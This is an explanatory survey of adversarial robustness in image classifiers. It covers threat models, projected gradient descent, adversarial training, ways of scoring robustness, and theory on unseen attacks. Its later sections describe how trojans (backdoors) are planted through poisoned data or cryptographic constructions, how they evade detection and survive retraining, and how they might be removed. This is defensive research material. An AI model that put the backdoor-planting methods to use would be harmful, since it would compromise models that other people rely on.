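# Robustness of image classifiers to unseen attacks and implanted trojans

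## Adversarial attacks, trojans and how robustness is scored

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "dog", "lorry" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from pictures that people have labelled. They are accurate on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make them fail. The attacker can alter a picture before the trained network classifies it, often so slightly that a person notices nothing; researchers call the result an adversarial example. The attacker can also interfere during training to plant a trojan (also called a backdoor), a hidden behaviour that occurs only when a picture contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A classifier is robust to the extent that it still gives right answers under such attacks.

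Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, date the first trojan attacks on neural networks to 2017. Adversarial examples are a few years older. The usual example of the danger is a self-driving car that misreads a road sign, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, doubt that many real attackers would profit from that. Ad blocking is a more practical example. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, point out that online advertisers alter pixels in their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

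### How a classifier learns, and where attackers interfere

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers, $x$. In CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so $x$ holds 3,072 numbers. The network uses adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, to turn $x$ into one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the answer is. The usual one, cross-entropy, is large when the network gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. Training changes $\theta$ in small steps to reduce the average loss. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, determines the direction of each step.

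An attacker can use the same calculus. They hold the network's parameters $\theta$ fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the image $x$, which shows which pixels to brighten or darken to increase the loss.

With a trojan, the attacker changes what the network learns, usually by adding a trigger to some of the training pictures and relabeling them as a target class. If the attacker alters $M$ of $N$ training examples, the poison rate is $M/N$, normally a small fraction. According to Abad and colleagues, the attacker wants the network to perform well on unaltered pictures, so that nobody becomes suspicious, and to behave as the attacker intends whenever the trigger appears. A trigger can be a patch, a faint pattern or a natural feature such as a pair of glasses. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also list attacks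 that change the parameters of a finished model without altering the data.

Since the two attacks enter at different points, protection against one need not help with the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that training on adversarial examples may make a classifier more robust to small changes in each picture without revealing a trojan in the data. It adds that statistical methods that discard odd training examples do not guarantee robustness to small changes in a test picture.

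### Threat models and the size of a change

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may do anything, since the attacker could simply replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. Researchers therefore define a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want any mistake (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it queries. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle taken from cryptography, where only a small, replaceable secret such as a key stays hidden. They also argue that a defence cannot be tested scientifically without a threat model, because either no experiment could refute it or any experiment would.

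For attacks at test time, the attacker's abilities come down to a set of allowed changes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, write it as $\Delta$: the attacker may replace $x$ with $x + \delta$ for any $\delta$ in $\Delta$. They want a set small enough that the picture's true class never changes. The common choice is to limit a norm, a measure of the total size of $\delta$:

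$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An L∞ limit of $\varepsilon$ lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$. An L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few pixel values. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual L∞ limit is 4/255.

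Neither of the two CIFAR-10 sets of allowed changes contains the other. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the L∞ limit, but the change has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 is allowed under the L2 limit but is about 16 times the L∞ limit. Resistance to one kind of attack therefore doesn't by itself show resistance to the other.

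Both norms also match human perception poorly. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel, though the subject is plainly the same. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, add recolouring and small spatial distortions to the changes that fall outside the usual limits. Carlini and colleagues concede that L_p threat models, the family to which both norms belong, are "highly limited", but defend them because a classifier that fails under these models will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

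### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. They let the attacker move first:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change to a picture that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss low despite that change. Adversarial training tries to solve the whole problem by attacking the current batch of pictures at each step and then updating $\theta$ on the altered versions, with their correct labels.

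For the inner part the standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L∞ limit of $\varepsilon$ it goes as follows.

1. Start from the picture, or from a random point within the allowed set around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here; under an L2 limit the step follows the gradient itself.
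4. Wherever the total change now exceeds $\varepsilon$, cut it back to $\varepsilon$. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, typically ten times or more.

A single step of the full size $\varepsilon$ gives an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst change, because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed set. To examine this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The runs ended at many different peaks, but these were nearly equal in height, with no outliers. From this, the researchers conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone. The experiment is good evidence for the networks they examined but doesn't prove the conjecture, and they acknowledge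 that isolated higher peaks could exist. The conjecture also applies only to changes within the set $\Delta$ on which the network trained.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues define it, is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right under every change in $\Delta$. Leaving the picture unchanged counts as one of the changes in $\Delta$, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

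Checking every possible change to a picture is infeasible for networks of useful size. Researchers instead run an attack and count the pictures on which it fails. That count is an upper limit on the true figure, since a better attack might break more of them. A robust accuracy of 60% measured this way means that the true figure is at most 60%, and the score means very little unless the attack and its size are also reported. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks in which each one works only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. Mathematical certificates give lower limits, which are often far below the true figure.

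With several attacks there are two natural ways to combine the results. Average accuracy is the mean of the separate robust accuracies; the UA2 score of the ImageNet-UA benchmark is such a mean, over eight attacks. Union accuracy is the share of pictures that stay right under every attack in the set. Suppose a classifier sees ten pictures and three attacks, A, B and C, and a tick marks a right answer:

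| Picture | Clean | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |
| 5 | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| 6 | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| 7 | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – |
| 8 | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – |
| 9 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Right** | **8** | **5** | **4** | **6** | **2** |

Clean accuracy is 80%. The robust accuracies are 50%, 40% and 60%, so average accuracy is 50%. Union accuracy is 20%, because only pictures 1 and 2 are classified correctly under every attack. Calculating union accuracy requires the result for each picture under each attack, because the same totals of 5, 4 and 6 could give anything from 0% (if every picture were misclassified under at least one attack) to 40% (if the four pictures classified correctly under B were also classified correctly under A and C). Carlini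 and colleagues recommend scoring attacks this way, taking the worst result for each picture before averaging over the pictures.

Which figure matters depends on how the attacker chooses among attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, note that expected error is a sensible measure if the defender knows how often each attack will occur. If the attacker can try all three on each picture and keep whichever works, the 20% figure applies. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider this the more natural measure for security. Even union accuracy can overstate robustness because it allows only one attack per picture, and Tramèr and Boneh show that combining pixel noise with a small rotation can do more damage than either alone.

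### Attack success rate

The usual measure for trojans is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of images with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the attacker's target class. The test images should come from other classes, because if the target is "stop sign", labeling a real stop sign correctly doesn't show that the attack worked.

A low ASR does not show that a defence has restored the classifier's accuracy on pictures with the trigger. Suppose a defence has tried to remove a trojan, and the classifier is then tested on ten pictures that contain the trigger, none of them from the target class. It assigns one picture to the target class, five to their correct classes and four to other wrong classes. ASR is only 10%, but robust accuracy under the trigger is also low, at 50%.

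*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of trojan attacks and defences, reports both numbers for this reason. They add up to at most 100%, and any gap (40 points in the example) is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong in some other way. Across many pairs of attack and defence, the gap was smallest on CIFAR-10, larger on a set of traffic signs with 43 classes, larger again on CIFAR-100 (similar small pictures in 100 classes) and largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes, since more classes allow more wrong answers. That is probably part of the reason, but some of the gap must be ordinary error, because the network gets only about 58% of Tiny ImageNet pictures right after normal training, with no trojan and no trigger, against about 94% on CIFAR-10. Readers therefore need clean accuracy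 as well as the other two numbers to tell how much the defence failed to repair.

It also shows when a defence has ruined the classifier's accuracy. A ten-class network that guesses at random has an ASR of about 10%, the same as in the example. Scores that combine ASR with clean accuracy can obscure this damage. The defence effectiveness rate, which Wu and colleagues use, takes the fall in ASR, subtracts the fall in clean accuracy, adds 1 and halves the result. A defence that cuts ASR from 100% to 10% by reducing a network with 90% clean accuracy to random guessing scores 0.55, compared with 0.50 for doing nothing.

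### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

Much the same holds for attacks at test time. A classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly stable under attack but useless. Less extreme versions of the problem are common, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 robust models from the RobustBench ranking by comparing them with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The mean loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ limit and 3.5 under the L2 limit, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because no figure was published for the exact one, so the decimals are unreliable. The overall drop is still clear, because only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

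Whether the loss of clean accuracy is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the L∞ limit in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. If the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong and all errors are equally harmful, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of incoming images. The threshold is lower if errors under attack are much more harmful. Carlini and colleagues also argue, without giving figures, that even a small loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and their consequences mild.

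Developers can choose how to balance clean accuracy against robustness. TRADES, a 2019 method described in *SORA* (2026), adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on clean pictures. The penalty measures how far an attack within $\Delta$ can shift the network's predicted probabilities, and increasing its weight puts more emphasis on robustness. Training against several attacks involves a similar choice. According to *RAMP* (2024), training on the worst attack for each picture gives good union accuracy but lower clean accuracy, while training on the average over attacks does the reverse. Researchers disagree about whether such a trade-off is unavoidable. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls it one of the most important flaws of adversarial training, but also cites theoretical work questioning whether it is inherent, and aims to raise clean and robust accuracy together.

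Comparing methods at one setting each can mislead, because users will want different balances between clean and robust accuracy. A better approach is to plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy for many models and look at the Pareto frontier, which consists of the models that no other tested model beats on one measure without being worse on the other. As a small example, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained two networks on CIFAR-10 pictures attacked at several strengths, with a setting $M$ that controls how often training uses clean pictures instead. The table gives accuracy in per cent at each attack size.

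| Network and setting | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, M = 1 | 92.08 | 86.44 | 80.44 | 66.69 | 43.45 |
| ResNet18, M = 2 | 92.77 | 87.01 | 80.58 | 66.83 | 44.85 |
| WideResNet-28-10, M = 1 | 94.19 | 88.98 | 82.62 | 69.40 | 48.27 |
| WideResNet-28-10, M = 2 | 94.56 | 88.49 | 82.32 | 68.87 | 46.63 |

For the smaller network, ResNet18, the second setting is better in every column, so the first is off the frontier. For the larger WideResNet, the second setting gains 0.37 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.64 points at 8/255, so both settings are on the frontier and the choice depends on what the user needs. Differences of this size can also come from the random start of training. Both WideResNets beat both ResNets on every measure because of the network, not $M$, so a fair comparison of training methods keeps the network fixed.

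A frontier's completeness depends on the models used to draw it. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) draw theirs by training several models with each method, using different limits on the attack, and testing each model at many points during training. A method that gets more runs has more chances to place a model on the frontier, so each method should get the same number.

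### What makes an attack unseen

An attack is unseen if the defender did not use it to train the model or tune the defence. Many papers call such attacks "unforeseen". Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer does not know about and that leaves the image's true class unchanged. The attacker may still know everything about the model.

An attack counts as unseen only if the defender used it for neither training nor tuning. Dai and colleagues formalise this with a "knowledge set", which contains every attack whose results the defender may use in choosing a model. Suppose a team trains ten networks against L∞ attacks, tests all ten against an attack that adds artificial fog to the picture, and publishes the one that did best. The fog attack is no longer unseen, even though no training picture contained fog, and the published score will tend to be too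 high. Everyone who uses a benchmark has to keep its attacks out of the knowledge set, so Kang and colleagues advise against training on theirs.

Attacks can also be unseen to different degrees. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a defender trains against L2 changes of length up to 0.50 and then meets one of 0.51. That change is only just outside the knowledge set, so good results against it are weaker evidence of robustness to unseen attacks than good results against fog. Casper and colleagues dealt with this problem by dropping two attacks, PGD and the fast gradient sign method, from a published collection of twenty, because their own training had used attacks of that kind.

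For trojans, the equivalent of an unseen attack is a trigger that the defender doesn't know. Information about the trigger can leak indirectly here too. For example, someone might repair a network on clean images but decide when to stop by watching the attack success rate (ASR) fall on images with the trigger. A real defender wouldn't have that information.

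## What theory proves about unseen attacks and hidden trojans

A proof can cover every attack in a set, including ones nobody has tried, while an experiment can only test attacks someone has already thought of. But a proof applies only to data and classifiers that meet its assumptions, and most existing proofs assume something much simpler than a real image classifier.

### A bound on the damage from an unseen attack

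Suppose a defender trains a classifier against one threat model and the attacker then uses a larger one. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call the defender's threat model the source, $S$, and the attacker's the target, $T$. For an image $x$, $S(x)$ is the set of altered versions that the defender trained against, and $T(x)$ contains all of these and more. If the attacker uses a different kind of alteration, such as recolouring, $T(x)$ is $S(x)$ plus the recoloured versions.

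Let $L_N(f)$ be the average loss of a classifier $f$ when an attacker replaces each image with the highest-loss version that threat model $N$ allows. The defender wants a small loss $L_T(f)$ under the target threat model $T$, but can measure only $\hat L_S(f)$, the loss under the source threat model $S$ on the available images. The gap between these two losses is the sum of a threat-model part, $L_T(f)-L_S(f)$, and a sample part, $L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)$.

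The sample part comes from having a limited number of images, and earlier researchers had bounded it. The threat-model part remains no matter how many images the defender collects.

To bound the threat-model part, Dai and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor $h$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a final classifier $g$, which turns those numbers into class scores. They define the variation of $h$ as the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of a picture, averaged over pictures:

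$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

Their theorem is then

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

Here $\sigma$ and $\rho$ are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. The scores change by at most $\sigma$ per unit of change in the features, and the loss changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of change in the scores. The proof compares the worst picture in $S(x)$ with the worst in $T(x)$. Both lie in $T(x)$, so on average their features differ by at most the variation. The final classifier multiplies that distance by at most $\sigma$, and the loss multiplies the result by at most $\rho$.

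For example, suppose a toy classifier reduces each picture to the brightness of its centre, $x_1$, and of its border, $x_2$. Its two features are $x_1$ and $5x_2$, its score is their sum, and a positive score means "dog". The loss on a dog picture is 1 minus the score, or zero if that is negative. A source attacker may change only $x_1$, by up to 0.1, which can lower the score by 0.1. A target attacker may change only $x_2$, also by up to 0.1, which can lower the score by 0.5. The threat-model part is therefore at most 0.4. The variation over the target is 1.0, with $\rho=1$ and $\sigma=\sqrt2$, so the theorem gives a limit of 1.41, which is valid but more than three times as high as 0.4.

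Raising the weight on the border from 5 to 50 leaves the loss and the variation under source attacks unchanged, but a target attacker can now add up to 4.9 to the loss. A defender who has never considered changes to the border cannot detect this. The same problem affects the theorem, because $V(h,T)$ is a maximum over $T(x)$, and nobody can compute that maximum for an attack that hasn't been described.

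Dai and colleagues partly solve this problem with an expansion function, an increasing function $s$ with $s(0)=0$ such that $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor the defender might learn. In the toy example, no such function exists if the border weight is unbounded. If training keeps it to at most $B$ times the centre weight, for some $B\geq1$, then $s(z)=Bz$ works. They prove a general version for linear features and L_p attacks, again on condition that the features don't stretch some directions vastly more than others. The function still depends on $T$, but because it is increasing, lowering the variation over the source lowers the bound for every target that has such a function. A training method called variation regularization is based on this idea.

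It is an open question whether deep networks have expansion functions. For each source they tried, Dai and colleagues measured both variations on 315 saved versions of a CIFAR-10 network, and they could always draw a straight line of moderate slope above all the points. They then used these slopes to predict the loss under larger attacks. For a network trained at an L∞ limit of 8/255 and attacked at 16/255, the predicted loss was 12.85 and the true loss was 2.44. With variation regularization, the predicted loss was 3.64 and the true loss was 1.76. The true loss exceeded the prediction in two of twelve such comparisons, so a slope fitted to existing networks doesn't guarantee an upper limit on the loss.

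The predicted losses are also too high to guarantee any accuracy. A misclassified picture has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), because its correct class has a probability of at most one half. An average loss must therefore be below 0.69 to rule out the possibility that every picture is misclassified, and the lowest of the twelve predictions was 1.16. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose. The bound is more useful as a reason to keep features stable than for certifying a network.

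### Threat models that conflict

Robustness to one attack can also rule out robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for artificial data with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example has one strong feature, $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ for some constant $\alpha$. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but with $d=3{,}072$ and $\alpha=2$ (so $\eta\approx 0.036$), the sign of their sum matches $y$ 97.7% of the time.

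A classifier that relies on $x_0$ withstands small L∞ changes but fails if the attacker can make one large change. If a classifier instead relies on the sum of the weak features, shifting each of them by $2\eta$, or 0.072, cuts its accuracy to 2.3%. But an attack with an L1 limit of 2, meaning that the absolute changes add up to at most 2, hardly affects this sum, whose typical size is 111.

No classifier can do well against both attacks. An L∞ attacker with a limit of $2\eta$ can shift the weak features of a class $+1$ example until they look exactly like those of class $-1$. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong feature of a class $-1$ example. The two altered examples follow the same distribution, so a classifier that gets one right must get the other wrong. The same holds with the classes swapped. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier errs at least half the time,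 which is no better than always answering $+1$.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L∞ noise and small rotations or shifts. They place the features on a grid, and the attacker hides the strong feature among the weak ones by moving it to one of $N$ positions. The average error is then at least one half minus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give only $N=49$, so that term may not be negligible.

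Photographs differ from such simple distributions. People can recognise a dog despite noise and rotation, so photographs must contain features that survive both. Tramèr and Boneh warn that results on simple distributions need not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Their CIFAR-10 experiments found a much milder conflict. Networks trained on a single attack reached 71.0% robust accuracy against L∞ changes and 66.2% against L1 changes. If the two didn't conflict, one network could in principle reach a union accuracy of 66.2%. The best network trained on both reached 61.1%. Imperfect training, rather than a real conflict, may explain some of that five-point shortfall.

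Combining pixel noise with a rotation makes the defender's task harder still, but not every combination does. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, against linear classifiers, an attacker gains nothing by blending two kinds of L_p noise if the blend uses part of each budget. Their CIFAR-10 networks behaved roughly this way. Blending L∞ and L1 noise lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, while blending L∞ noise and rotations lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in a simple statistical setting, no linear classifier beats trivial accuracy when the attacker combines L∞ and spatial changes. Deep networks aren't linear, so this result suggests a risk for them but doesn't prove one.

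### Spare capacity makes room for a trojan

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) show when a classifier can learn a trojan's hidden rule without getting worse at its ordinary task. Their result covers two-class problems and a learner that picks a classifier with the fewest training errors. They define memorization capacity as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that the learner's family of classifiers could label in any way while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly.

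Suppose the bottom-right pixel is black in every ordinary picture. A linear classifier's weight for that pixel then has no effect on ordinary pictures, so training can set it to anything. An attacker who adds pictures with a white pixel there, all labelled "cat", can cause training to set the weight so that a white pixel there triggers the label "cat". More generally, if pictures have $d$ pixel values but vary in only $s$ independent directions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least $d-s$. If the data fill the whole input space, as in one of Manoj and Blum's examples, the capacity can be zero, because any change to the classifier lowers its accuracy on ordinary data.

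They count capacity over sets of pictures bearing a permitted trigger, and prove that an attack meeting their definition of success exists if this capacity is at least one, but none exists if it is zero. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ triggers at once. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the complexity of the family of classifiers, not on the number of clean examples, so with enough clean data the poison rate can be arbitrarily small.

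This capacity is hard to calculate for a deep network, but it is very unlikely to be zero, since such networks can fit even randomly labelled pictures. The theorem therefore gives a plausible reason why trojans are easy to plant, but it does not help much in choosing a safer network. It also assumes that the learner fits the poisoned data perfectly, and a learner with a different objective may not learn the trojan.

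Adversarial training can defend against a trojan planted in the training data if the trigger is among the changes that the defender trains against. A clean picture of a 7 must then still be classified as a 7 when someone adds the trigger, but a poisoned copy carries the same trigger and the label 0. No classifier can satisfy both requirements. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, adversarial training either produces a classifier that resists the trigger or leaves an error rate high enough for the defender to reject the training set. The proof assumes that the defender knows the set of possible triggers and can find the best classifier under attack. Nobody knows how to find that classifier for deep networks.

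They tried an approximate version on MNIST with a small network and PGD. The trigger was an "X" in the top left corner, and poisoned images were labeled 0. The table gives percentages.

| Poison rate | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger success, ordinary training | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trigger success, adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Error on training pictures under attack, adversarial training | 9 | 13 | 24 | 27 | 41 |
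| Error on clean test pictures, adversarial training | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The trigger worked every time after ordinary training and at most 5% of the time after adversarial training, with similar results for other target digits. The third row shows the theorem's warning sign, which rises only from 9 to 13 at a poison rate of 5%. A defender without a clean set for comparison could easily miss that increase.

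The result is clear, but it is narrow because the trigger changed each pixel value by at most 0.3, the same limit used in training. The defender therefore already had the right threat model and lacked only the trigger's pattern. The usual L∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is about a tenth of 0.3, and a visible sticker or a pair of glasses would fall well outside it.

### Trojans that no efficient test can find

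A customer who pays a company to train a classifier may want to check it for trojans. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that in some cases no practical check can succeed. In their setting, the company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any input so that the classifier gets it wrong. They call the trojan undetectable if no algorithm running in reasonable (polynomial) time can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. Here "black-box" and "white-box" describe the customer's access to the classifier, not the attacker's.

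Their black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody else can feasibly forge one. The company adds a signature check to the network and treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the network's answer. A customer who found such an input would have forged a signature, so testing on ordinary pictures can't feasibly reveal the backdoor. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The construction isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone who reads the parameters.

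The white-box construction is more surprising but covers a much smaller class of networks. It concerns random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer:

$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Honest training draws the $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and learns only the output weights $w_i$. The dishonest company draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random but has a secret direction built into it, so that for some small vector $k$, every $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is close to one half plus a whole number. Adding $k$ to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which changes the sign of every term and therefore the answer. Finding the secret direction is at least as hard as certain lattice problems on which post-quantum cryptography relies. The company needs to tamper only with the random numbers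 and can run the prescribed algorithm on the customer's own data. However, anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to learn $k$.

This result also matters for robustness to test-time attacks. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. If someone can plant an undetectable trojan in that method, there is another classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, but no efficient test can distinguish it from the robust one. Any attack that an evaluator could feasibly run without the key, including PGD, would give essentially the same robust accuracy for both.

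Further training does not always remove a trojan. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same answers but its gradient is zero for every loss function. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged. They show that the signature trojan can survive further training this way, but leave open whether a white-box undetectable trojan can.

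The white-box proofs cover networks whose hidden layer stays random (the second uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs), whereas engineers train all the layers of a modern image classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues call these results a proof of concept. The theorems also concern a malicious trainer, but most image trojans in the research literature come from poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on how secret those trojans can be. If the rule that recognises the trigger reaches the network only through the labels of training examples, then training has learned the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to reconstruct it. The attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, because the network couldn't learn it either.

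Kaneko's defender needs examples that contain the trigger, which someone facing an unknown trojan usually lacks. The proof is about reconstructing the trigger rule and doesn't show that anyone can detect or remove the trojan. Kaneko's experiments also use language models rather than image classifiers. Still, the proof means that the cryptographic results are no reason to give up on finding trojans in poisoned image classifiers. Experiments are needed to measure how well detectors find them.

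### Removing a trojan without finding it

An undetectable trojan may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing one to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Its example is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the method picks a random number $u$, uses $P$ to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, then uses $P$ again to add the two results. With $n=100$ and $u=77$, the sum $20+30$ becomes $97+53$, which is 50 modulo 100. The chance that any of the three calls is wrong is at most about 45%, so a majority vote over many choices of $u$ is almost always right. A wrong answer planted at $20+30$ no longer matters, because the method hardly ever uses $P$ to compute that sum.

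Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to trained models. They query the suspect model at random inputs that look like ordinary data, and combine the outputs into a prediction for the input of interest. They assume nothing about the model that they can't check directly, but they assume a good deal about the true labels. If the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, the method can correct one prediction at a time. If they are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few inputs, it can produce a whole clean model.

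Image labels don't obviously meet either condition. Whether a photograph shows a dog isn't a simple polynomial in its pixel values and doesn't depend on just a few pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to a picture several times and combines the predictions, is easier to apply to images. The 2022 paper proves that a version of it neutralises any trojan whose trigger is much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise to counter it eventually ruins accuracy on clean pictures. The 2024 paper describes the weakness more generally. Smoothing relies on the model being right at most points near the picture, and a malicious trainer can corrupt the predictions throughout that region.

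### Does a network accept too many images?

A theory of adversarial examples that didn't depend on a particular threat model would be useful against unseen attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose one in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until that probability exceeds 0.9.

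They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure is the participation ratio, $(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2/\sum_j\lambda_j^2$, where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $k$. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. On ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs.

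Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks confidently accept exponentially more images as "cat" than people do, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They call this exponential misalignment. A set that fills almost the whole space is close to every picture, including pictures of dogs, so a small change to a picture is enough to move it into the set. They predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional sets, and found this across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Even the most robust ones, at about 71% robust accuracy, had a ratio of around 250. For their lowest-dimensional classes, with ratios of about 80 to 140, some samples looked like a recognisable deer, dog or horse, while those from standard networks looked like noise.

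The correlation is striking, but it doesn't show that high dimension causes the weakness, because adversarial training might reduce both separately. The threshold of 0.9 may also exaggerate the trend. Standard networks often exceed 95% confidence on test pictures, while robust ones typically give 60–70%, so the same threshold selects only robust networks' unusually confident cases. The comparison with people is also uneven, because it uses existing photographs rather than every image a person would call a cat. A person would still see a cat after slight noise was added in any of the 3,072 directions.

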